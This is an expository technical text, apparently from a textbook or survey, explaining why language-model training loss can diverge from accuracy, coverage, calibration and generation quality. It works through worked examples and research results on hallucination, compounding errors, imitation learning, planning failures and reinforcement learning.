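Some of the variation is more than measurement noise. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3 checkpoints a few solved arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that calculates gives 8, while one that continues the pattern gives 4. The model with 32 billion weights got 81% of such problems right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none right at 2.19 trillion, and 82% right at 2.21 trillion. The training loss showed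 no comparable jump, and scores on ten ordinary datasets were stable.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The swings remained when they measured probabilities instead of counting right answers. One more training step hardly changed the results, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a problem compete for a network's limited capacity, and that recent training text can influence which one prevails. The tests show that two checkpoints from one run, with nearly the same loss, can behave very differently on a particular kind of question. However, the tests deliberately contain misleading patterns, so they don't show that ordinary abilities fluctuate in the same way.

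### Why a more accurate model can have a higher loss

Consider three models answering questions with two options. To keep the calculation simple, each model always gives its chosen answer the same probability, here called its confidence. If $a$ is the share of questions it gets right and $c$ is its confidence, its average loss is

$$L = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Loss if confidence equalled accuracy |
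|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 85% | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| C | 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Model A has the lowest loss and the lowest accuracy. Model B makes fewer mistakes, but its loss on each one is 4.61 nats, compared with 1.61 for model A. Model C is right most often, but its loss is 0.51 nats even on correct answers because it gives them a probability of only 0.6.

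This example follows Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), who calculate in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* how accurate a model must be for its loss to match another's. With a confidence of 0.99, model B would need an accuracy of 89.3% to match model A's loss. The required accuracy rises with confidence, up to 100% for a model that is completely certain.

The table's last column suggests a partial remedy. Dividing model B's scores by 2.65 before softmax lowers its confidence to 0.85 and its loss from 0.70 to 0.42, without changing any of its answers. When all three models are adjusted this way, the most accurate one has the lowest loss. A developer can choose the divisor on validation text, but real models are more confident about some answers than others, so a single divisor won't correct every error in confidence.

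Veličković and colleagues tested how often loss and accuracy disagree by training a small transformer to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They trained it on strings of up to 16 digits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of those lengths, checkpoints with lower loss tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and the accuracy score. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with lower loss tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses.

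### One mistake in a long text

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a model can have a low average loss on a string it copies incorrectly. The model receives a string of 0s and 1s, then a stop symbol, and has to copy the string. Suppose it copies 1,000 zeros correctly and with great confidence, and then the last 0 is changed to a 1. In the models covered by the proof, changing one digit in a long enough string hardly affects the output probabilities, so the model writes 1,000 zeros again and gets the copy wrong. If it gives the final 1 a probability of one in a million, that digit's loss is 13.8 nats, which adds only 0.014 nats to the average.

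The proof makes several assumptions:

- The model is a transformer of the usual kind for language models, with position encodings that meet a technical condition called compactness. The paper says most encodings in common use meet it.
- The model always outputs the more probable digit, and its probabilities never fall below some fixed positive number.
- There is an endless string for which the model can copy the opening digits correctly, however many there are, with a confidence that stays above one half by a fixed margin.

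Under these assumptions, for every sufficiently large length, the model copies some string incorrectly, and its average loss on that string is almost the same as on one it copies correctly. If its confidence on the correct copies is close to 1, both losses are close to 0. The last assumption is very strong, since a real model has a limited context and nobody can test it on strings of every length. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

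Veličković and colleagues tested a small transformer and Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, on strings of zeros and on the same strings ending in 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the average losses on the two kinds of string moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier because it sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its answer too soon.

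For a task where every token has to be right, it is therefore better to count complete correct answers or measure the loss on the tokens that matter. But even when a model gives the correct sentence a lower perplexity, the difference can have several causes. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself" in four open models. On one measure, the words that made one sentence correct explained at most half of the difference in perplexity in the grammar tests. Some of the rest is expected, since changing a word also changes the context for every token after it. Still, the lower perplexity doesn't prove that the model relied only on the grammatical cue.

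### Coverage and success after post-training

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes produces a good answer that can be rewarded. In hundreds of attempts, a model with a 5% chance of producing the right answer will produce it many times, while a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance probably won't produce it at all.

The average loss can hide this difference. Suppose each problem in a test has one right answer.

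| Model | Probability of the right answer | Average loss per answer | Success in 1 attempt | Success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.05 on every problem | 3.00 | 5% | 99% |
| E | 0.9 on 80% of problems, 0.00001 on 20% | 2.39 | 72% | 80% |

Model E is better for someone who wants one answer, but model D is better for someone who can make 100 attempts and reliably recognise a correct one. On a fifth of the problems, model E also produces almost no correct answers for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

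Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a quantity they call the coverage profile. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ in the source of the training data, and $q(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability, then

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile is the share of answers from the source that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely, so a low value means good coverage. At $N = 100$ it is 0 for model D and 0.2 for model E. The KL divergence is the average, over the source's answers, of the logarithm of the source's probability divided by the model's, so it combines many small errors and a few enormous ones into one number. The coverage profile counts only the errors too large for $N$ attempts to overcome.

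Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage of a task's correct answers is necessary and sufficient for success when a model makes about $N$ attempts and the best one counts. The link between coverage and success is less certain for reinforcement learning. The training data must also contain good answers, because even a perfect match to data without them doesn't help.

A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage. For $N$ above $e$, the paper proves that

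$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{\text{KL}}{\ln N - 1}$$

But the KL divergence here is for the whole answer. An excess loss of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens. At $N = 100$, the formula then gives an upper bound of 2.8 on the share of badly covered answers, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1.

The paper's main theorem gives a better bound for the model that assigns the highest probability to the training examples. This bound doesn't depend directly on the length of the answers, and part of it shrinks as $N$ grows. Every training answer that the model makes $N$ times too unlikely adds at least $\ln N$ nats to its loss, compared with the true probabilities. A model with many such answers would have a higher training loss than the true probabilities, so it couldn't be the best fit.

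A model can have good coverage even when its expected loss is infinite. Suppose an unfair coin lands heads once in 1,000 tosses on average, and a model learns from 100 tosses. There is a 90% chance that all 100 are tails, and the best-fitting model then gives heads a probability of 0. Its expected loss is infinite because heads will eventually come up, but it fails to cover only one toss in 1,000 on average.

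The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights matches the source exactly, and that training finds the best-fitting weights. Chen and colleagues analysed actual gradient descent only for a simplified model that trains just its output weights. In that model, plain gradient descent can produce worse coverage for longer answers, and rescaling the gradients removes this dependence on length.

Researchers tested the idea by training models on a graph-reasoning task where they could calculate the true probabilities. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well when the model had few attempts, but coverage was clearly the better predictor when it had many. The KL divergence rose roughly in proportion to sequence length, while final coverage stayed about the same. These results support the theory on a small,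 controlled task, not on a large language model trained on web text.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of ordinary text, so developers can't calculate coverage directly, but they can measure pass@k, the share of problems with at least one success in $k$ attempts. The developers of the Ling 2.0 models, described in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), tested checkpoints' potential to choose where to start reinforcement learning, and also tracked pass@k. In robotics, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that checkpoints with better pass@k at large $k$ did better after further training, even when their single-attempt success rates were similar. An earlier checkpoint outperformed the final one, which had begun to fit its training data too closely.

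Choosing a model by loss or by pass@k can also lead to similar choices. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models on human chess games and tested them on puzzles. For a fixed amount of computation, nearly the same balance of network size and training text gave the lowest validation loss, the highest success rate on one attempt and the highest rate of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. Coverage therefore matters most when candidate models distribute their errors differently, or when a model will have many attempts.

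### Choosing a checkpoint for later use

The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss isn't always the best one to release. In its 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on example answers written by people. The held-out loss began to rise after one epoch, but the researchers trained for 16 because more epochs improved both human ratings and the scores of a network trained to predict those ratings.

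Validation loss and ratings differ because the loss depends on one particular written answer, while raters judge the answer the model writes. If a question has ten equally good answers and the model becomes very confident in one of them, its loss on the other nine rises, but a rater who sees the model's answer has no reason to object. The result applies to a small set of example answers, so it isn't a reason to ignore a rising loss in pretraining, where the aim is to learn from a huge range of text.

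Longer pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune, even if the base model keeps improving. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) calls this "catastrophic overtraining" and demonstrates it in pretrained models of several sizes and designs. After very long pretraining, changes to the weights damage a model more, so fine-tuning can leave it worse than a checkpoint with less pretraining. The paper's theory implies that the problem is especially severe when the fine-tuning task is very different from pretraining, and that regularising the fine-tuning may not prevent it.

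Training small models on hundreds or thousands of tokens per weight may have this drawback. The paper doesn't establish how the optimizer, the training text and the objective affect its severity, so it doesn't give a general limit on the number of tokens. In the chess experiments, pretrained checkpoints that were stronger than others of the same size consistently remained stronger after fine-tuning, at least within the range tested.

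Training settings matter as well as the length of the run. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* fine-tuned five groups of pretrained models on reasoning problems. Models with a lower pretraining loss usually did better, but in three of the groups some did worse than models with a higher loss. So the weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss was not always the best choice for a model that would be fine-tuned later.

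Wen and colleagues used their tests with misleading patterns to pick two checkpoints for post-training. The one saved after 4.5 trillion tokens did well on the tests, and the one saved after 4.9 trillion did badly. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 29.8% for the later one. After general post-training, it resisted 53% of attacks in which someone writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue, compared with 21% for the later one. They picked these two checkpoints because they were so different, so the gap is larger than one would expect between two random checkpoints. But the earlier one also did better than nearby checkpoints and the final base model.

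A sensible procedure is to use held-out loss to narrow the choice to a few checkpoints, then give each a short version of the planned post-training and compare the results on the tasks that matter. This takes more compute than comparing losses.

### Calibration and false statements

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 70% should be true. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so training for low loss encourages calibration. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a calibrated model will produce some false statements, known as hallucinations.

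Suppose a model is trained only on true statements about people's birthdays. In new text from the same source, 5% of the statements are about people who don't appear in the training text, and people's names give no clue to their birthdays. A calibrated model must also make about 5% of its statements about such people. Since it can't tell which date is right, it gives all 365 dates the same probability. It is therefore wrong about these people 364 times out of 365, so about 4.99% of all its statements are false.

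The 5% is called the missing mass. A classic statistical method estimates it from the share of training statements that occur exactly once. If 50,000 of a million statements do, the missing mass is about 5%. The argument is therefore a reason to expect errors mainly about arbitrary facts that rarely appear in the training text. It is no reason to expect errors about facts that appear often, such as the capital of France.

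The result requires a calibrated model, unseen facts that cannot be worked out from the training text, and many more plausible falsehoods than truths. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the original framework covers only text that a model produces without being given a question, and that it defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the source of the training documents. Whether a statement counts as a fact or a hallucination therefore depends on that source, regardless of whether the statement is true.

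*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Vempala and others, extends the argument to models that answer questions. It treats generation as at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. If no method can reliably tell a person's real birthday from 364 wrong dates, a model can't reliably produce the right date either. The analysis doesn't depend on next-token prediction or on transformers, so changing the network's design wouldn't avoid the problem. In one of the paper's examples, none of three popular chatbots gave the correct title or year when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation.

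One reply is that a model can avoid false statements by saying "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, and post-training can teach it to do so. This is compatible with the theorem, because such a model is no longer a calibrated predictor of its training text, where "Her birthday is" is almost always followed by a date. The 2025 paper makes a similar point and adds that many tests discourage caution. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know".

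Another reply is that a model can look facts up. A search result in the context can make the right date highly probable, so the model can be both calibrated and correct. The 2025 paper says its analysis also covers systems with search, and that holds when the search doesn't settle the question. The argument is best understood as a reason why low loss alone can't eliminate false statements, not as a proof that every useful system must make them. Sampling errors that build up over a long answer are a separate problem.

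A lower loss doesn't always mean fewer false statements, either. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They trained one version in the ordinary way and another with differential privacy, which limits each passage's influence on the weights and adds random noise to the updates. The private model had lower perplexity on many of the science topics. But when the models wrote articles on these topics, an automatic check against Wikipedia found support for 53.6% of the private model's claims and 56.1% of the ordinary model's.

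Privacy training made the model's probabilities more even, which may explain both results. As with models A and B, a less confident model can have a lower loss while making more mistakes. But the experiment is a limited test of held-out loss because the science articles were part of the fine-tuning data. It also used one fairly old model and an unusual training method, and the automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about whether a source supported a claim.

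## Generating text with a trained predictor

A language model outputs only probabilities for the next token. To produce a text, a separate program runs the model in a loop:

1. Run the model on the context to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one token.
3. Add it to the end of the context.
4. Go back to step 1, or stop if the token is the special one that marks the end of a text or if the output has reached a length limit.

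Given the context "So long and thanks for", the program might choose "all". The model then receives "So long and thanks for all" and calculates a new set of probabilities. Generating a 500-token answer takes 500 of these rounds, and the model's weights don't change.

### Choosing a token

The simplest rule for choosing the next token, called greedy choice, always takes the most probable one. Sampling instead picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3 after "a cup of", greedy choice always produces "tea", while sampling produces "coffee" 30% of the time.

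Most systems let the user or developer adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The table shows the effect on three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
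| 0.7 | 0.771 | 0.185 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy choice. Developers often combine temperature with a cut-off called top-p, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Wu and colleagues tested their models with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. With those settings, the program would never choose the third token in the table, because the probabilities of the first two add up to 0.956.

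The training loss doesn't determine any of these settings, because it depends on the model's probabilities and not on how a token is chosen from them. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies, so sampling from a perfect predictor at a temperature of 1 would reproduce the mix of texts in its source. But people often want something other than that mix, such as the right answer to a question. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on every question in a test, greedy choice gets every question right, while sampling gets 70% right on average. When someone can make many attempts and check them, extra attempts with greedy choice don't help because they all come out the same.

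Greedy choice doesn't necessarily find the most probable text either. Suppose that after "She moved to" a model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "London" 0.4. After "the", ten nouns each have a probability of 0.1, while after "London" a full stop has a probability of 0.9. Greedy choice picks "the" and then one of the nouns, a continuation with a probability of 0.06. "London" followed by a full stop has a probability of 0.36.

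### Errors that stay in the context

During training the context is always real text, but during generation it soon consists largely of the model's own output, so an early error can cause later ones. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112 instead of 102. If the next step is to add 5, the most natural continuation is 117, which is consistent with the context but wrong. Held-out loss doesn't measure this effect, because the model predicts each token from the real preceding text, even if its earlier predictions were wrong.

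A well-known argument concludes that long outputs are bound to fail. If each token has a chance $\epsilon$ of being an error from which the text can't recover, and the errors are independent, the chance that a text of $L$ tokens contains none is

$$(1-\epsilon)^L$$

| Chance of an error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
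| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trace versions of this argument to several lines of research and to Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models. Their formal version assumes that there is only one correct response and counts every departure from it as an error. This assumption suits multiplication, but a letter or a summary can be written acceptably in many ways, and an unexpected word in one is usually harmless.

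### Are the errors independent?

Errors probably cluster in difficult texts. Suppose the model never makes an error on half of all requests and has an error rate of 2% per token on the other half. The average rate is still 1%, but 57% of texts have no errors after 100 tokens, compared with 37% if the rate were 1% for every request.

Some tokens within a text also carry more risk than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small number of key tokens determine whether a long text holds together, while grammar and the growing context make the rest nearly certain. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, its formula is

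$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1% each, and the others have a rate of 0.001%, the text is correct 81% of the time. By the formula, it has 0.21 errors on average. Spreading these evenly over all 1,000 tokens also gives 81%, so the unevenness has almost no effect on the result. The argument for optimism depends on the average number of errors growing more slowly than the length of the text. If every new page has as many key tokens as the last, the chance of a correct text still falls exponentially.

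An error can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a rough formula in which the error rate at step $t$ is

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

where $\bar q$ is the rate in a clean context and $c$ is the effect of earlier errors. With a $\bar q$ of 1% and a $c$ of 0.01, the rate reaches 2.7% by step 100. The paper doesn't fit $c$ to any data. Even if the formula is right, it leaves the 37% unchanged, because a text without errors so far has none in its context. It means that texts with one error tend to collect more.

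*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this effect self-conditioning and describes a test of one way to reduce it in Gemma 3 12B on a long, multi-turn task. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context significantly improved performance, while prompting models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem. Removing the older turns worked because the task never needed them. Some of the improvement may also have come from other benefits of a shorter context, rather than from removing old errors.

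### Can the text recover?

The assumption that no error can be repaired matters most. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of taking a text off track, but each later token has a 10% chance of bringing it back. As the texts get longer, the share on track settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%.

Language models sometimes recover from errors in the text they are continuing. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into partly written solutions to mathematics problems and let models continue from there. All the models recovered in some cases, including Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose developers didn't advertise any training for self-correction. Some corrected the result without comment, and others wrote sentences such as "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". Inserted errors may be easier to detect than a model's own,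 which it predicted as plausible continuations, so models may recover less often in ordinary use.

In the ordinary loop, a model can correct an earlier token only by writing more text. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loop that returns to a window of recent tokens and can replace them. The model needs a small amount of extra training for this. A separate program can also check the output and restart generation from an earlier point.

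The formula is therefore correct for unrecoverable errors, but it is no reason to expect their rate to be 1%, or to stay the same as texts get longer.

### The quadratic bound for imitation

A related argument comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded demonstrations. Next-token training is a special case, with a writer as the expert and each token as an action. A self-driving car trained by imitation may drift slightly towards the edge of the road, where its camera shows views missing from the expert's recordings. It is then more likely to make another mistake.

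Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on the imitator's losses grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose the imitator has a chance $\epsilon$ of a mistake at each step in situations the expert would encounter, and that after its first mistake it might do everything wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ of $T$ can then cost up to $T-t+1$ mistakes, so the expected total is at most

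$$\epsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, the limit is about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 20 in 200 steps. If mistakes had no consequences, the limit for 100 steps would be 0.1. Ross and Bagnell addressed this by letting the learner act during training and gradually shifting control from the expert to the learner. They tested this on a racing game and a version of Mario Bros.

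Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that the quadratic growth isn't inevitable if training uses the logarithmic loss, as language models do. They compare the expert's expected total score with the learner's and call the difference regret. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

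$$\text{regret} \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models, and $R$ is the largest possible total score. The older bound has an extra factor of $H$, the number of steps. If someone scores a whole text from 0 to 1, $R$ is 1 and the new bound doesn't depend on the text's length. If every token earns up to one point, $R$ equals $H$, and the new bound grows in proportion to the length rather than to the length squared.

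The logarithmic loss, added up over a text, measures how well the model predicts the text as a whole. Suppose the expert always writes the same 100-token answer to a question, and a candidate model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.99. Its loss is only 0.01 nats per token, but 1 nat per answer. After 50 demonstrations, its total loss is 50 nats higher than that of a model that matches the expert exactly, so the demonstrations are strong evidence against it. Reading its own output also doesn't make the candidate's first departure from the expert's answer more likely, because until then its text is identical to the expert's.

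The guarantee is weaker for an expert that acts partly at random, as people do when they write. The regret then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. When every step earns a score, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length of the task. The theorem also assumes that some candidate matches the expert exactly and that longer tasks don't require a more complex set of candidates.

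Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, regret hardly grew as they lengthened the task from 50 to 500 steps. In their language experiment, a small transformer learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, but with the same number of demonstrations, it did worse on longer completions. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex network, and a rough measure of complexity based on the size of the expert's weights did rise with length. That explanation is compatible with the theory, but length still affected performance in the experiment most like text generation.

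A real network is unlikely to match the probabilities of human text exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when no candidate model matches the source, measuring error as the squared distance between their distributions over whole texts. In some constructed cases, the best candidate has an error of at most $\epsilon^2$, but next-token training picks one whose error grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the text's length in tokens, until it reaches a constant. Changing the loss for each token can't remove this growth in the worst case. A different statistical method can, but it is computationally impractical.

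These are worst cases, so they don't show that ordinary language models degrade this fast. Foster and colleagues' guarantee also holds when the mismatch is small by a stricter measure, which heavily penalises a model for assigning far too little probability to real texts. Still, the mathematics doesn't support the claim that errors must compound, or the claim that the logarithmic loss prevents this in practice.

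### When the model never learns the first step

The compounding-error argument assumes that the model predicts each token well when the context is correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a different problem, in which teacher forcing itself prevents the model from learning to do so.

The task uses a graph with several separate paths leading out from a centre point. The model receives the centre, a goal at the end of one path and a shuffled list of the connections, and must write the points on the path from the centre to the goal. Finding this path from the centre requires comparing all the paths, but tracing it back from the goal is easy because only one connection leads into each point along the way.

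Suppose the right path is 7, 31, 12, 58, with 7 at the centre and 58 as the goal. During training, the model is given "7, 31" before it predicts 12, so it can look for the connection that starts at 31. It can find 58 from 12 in the same way. This shortcut works for every point after the first step and requires no planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

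The shortcut can't predict 31, because several connections start at 7. To choose correctly, the model has to trace the path back from the goal. Once the shortcut predicts the other points, only the loss on 31 still pushes the network to learn the tracing. That loss gives little guidance, because a tracing procedure with one wrong step usually produces a wrong answer. If each of five steps in the procedure could use any of ten operations, there would be 100,000 combinations, and only one might lower the loss.

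Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on 200,000 such graphs until the models fitted the training set perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than picking a path at random, with accuracy of about 50% for two paths and 20% for five. To check for the shortcut, the researchers supplied a random first step, and in nearly every setting the models followed that path to its end almost 100% of the time.

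Training on the same paths written backwards greatly improved the results, even for models that started from random weights. The networks could therefore represent and learn the solution, but the original order of the answer, together with teacher forcing, kept them from finding it.

This failure occurs entirely at the first step, so it doesn't depend on the length of the output. A program that checks for errors could try every path until one reached the goal, but then the program, rather than the predictor, would be solving the task. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) points out that the two problems can combine, since a wrong first step leads to further errors during generation.

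The evidence comes from one artificial, minimal planning task. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that something similar could happen with novels, where a writer may have to plan the backstory before writing the opening conflict. A model could learn to write resolutions that fit what came before without learning to plan for them. They didn't test this, and *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also treats the extension to more complex planning as a conjecture.

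### A guarantee for longer passages

Cao and Vempala prove a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. A distinguisher is a program that reads the beginning of a document and the next $k$ tokens and outputs 0 or 1. For the path task, it could output 1 if the path misses the goal. If it outputs 1 equally often for the model's continuations and the real ones, it can't distinguish them. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the next-token loss can produce a model for which these two frequencies differ by at most a chosen margin $\epsilon$, for every distinguisher of limited size and running time.

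The proof turns a successful distinguisher into a better model. If a distinguisher finds a flaw in the model's continuations, multiplying down the probabilities of the continuations it flags gives a new model with a lower loss. With an average difference of $\alpha$ between the distinguisher's outputs for the two kinds of text, the loss falls by at least

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

nats per token. A slightly larger network can carry out this correction. So if the best slightly larger network improves the loss by less than $\epsilon^2/4k$, no distinguisher within the limits can have an advantage greater than $\epsilon$. Nobody has to know which flaws to look for. The required network size grows with $k$, but not with the length of the document.

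The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, which read tokens one at a time and carry a set of values forward as memory. It doesn't cover transformers. The network's running time can also grow exponentially with $k$, which may be unavoidable for tasks such as factoring large numbers.

The theorem is also hard to apply in practice because it depends on very small improvements in loss. For passages of 100 tokens and a margin of 0.1, the relevant improvement is 0.000025 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only the random seed moves the loss by about 0.02, 800 times as much. Developers couldn't detect such an improvement by comparing two ordinary training runs.

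The guarantee also applies only to text that continues the opening of a real document. It covers the next $k$ tokens, including the effect of the model reading its own output, but covering a 10,000-token answer would require $k = 10{,}000$ and a correspondingly larger network.

The theorem is compatible with the path-finding failure because it assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest expected loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models fitted their training graphs perfectly but guessed on new ones, so their expected loss was far above the minimum. With five paths, guessing gives an expected loss of at least ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on the first step, while a model that had learned to trace the path would have almost none. Cao and Vempala leave open how much training text is needed to find the best weights, and they don't analyse gradient descent. Low next-token loss can therefore require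 planning over a long passage even when ordinary training fails to teach a model to plan.

### Predicting several tokens at once

If the next-token objective has the right minimum but training doesn't reach it, a different objective might help. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried one that asks the model to predict the whole path without seeing any of it. They kept the targets but replaced the earlier points in the context with identical blanks. If $g$ is the description of the graph and $r_i$ is the $i$th point on the path, the change is

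$$\sum_i \ln p(r_i \mid g, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_i \ln p(r_i \mid g, i)$$

Training maximises the sum in both cases. The shortcut no longer works, because the model isn't given the previous point. In most settings this objective was too hard, and the models couldn't fit even the training set. But on some of the easier graphs, they learned the task and solved new examples. For one graph, accuracy on later points rose first, as one would expect if the model was working backwards from the goal.

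Predicting tokens separately can produce mismatched words when several answers are possible. Suppose a text continues with "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A model that predicts both words at once, before the first is chosen, gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each as the first word, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each as the second. Choosing the words independently would produce "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. The path task avoids this problem because each graph has only one right answer.

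Developers can also train a model to predict tokens further ahead as an extra task and still generate text one token at a time. Doing this occasionally lowered held-out loss in the augmentation experiments on repeated text, but those experiments measured ordinary next-token loss, so they don't show whether the models got better at planning.

### Training on the model's own output

Reinforcement learning changes both the text the model trains on and what determines each update. Developers give the model a task, have it generate complete answers, and score each one with a reward. In the version now common for mathematics and programming, a program calculates the reward by checking the final answer or running tests on the code.

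Wu and colleagues, a team from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, write both objectives in the same notation. If $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, next-token training maximises the logarithm of the probability of each token $x_t$ in an existing text:

$$J_{\text{text}}(\theta) = \sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of sequences that the model itself produces:

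$$J_{\text{reward}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the token the program chose, $s_t$ is the context at that point, and $r$ is the reward. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every $r$ before the last token is 0.

The updates in next-token training and reinforcement learning look similar. Next-token training follows the gradient of $\ln \pi_\theta(x_t \mid \dots)$, which raises the probability of the token in the text. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of $\ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, multiplied by the difference between the reward that came after that token and a baseline. Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only one is correct, with a reward of 1. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.25, the multiplier is 0.75 for tokens in the correct answer and −0.25 for tokens in the wrong ones.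 The update therefore makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all four answers are wrong, every multiplier is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

All the tokens in an answer share its reward, so a pointless remark in a correct solution also becomes more probable. Over many attempts, such remarks should also appear in wrong answers, which make them less probable, so the two effects should mostly cancel.

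The two objectives favour different probabilities. If "tea" follows "a cup of" 70% of the time in the training text, next-token prediction favours giving "tea" a probability of 70%. If a program gives a reward of 1 for "tea" and 0 for "coffee", maximising the reward favours a probability of 100%.

| Probability of "tea" | Average loss on the text | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
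| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.99 |

The loss is lowest at a probability of 0.7, while the reward keeps rising as the probability approaches 1. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which preserves some of that model's variety.

During reinforcement learning, the model generates text conditioned on its own earlier output, so the updates cover contexts that contain its own mistakes. An answer that contains an error but corrects it and reaches the right result earns the full reward. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* suggests that this may be why reinforcement learning has been so effective at strengthening self-correction.

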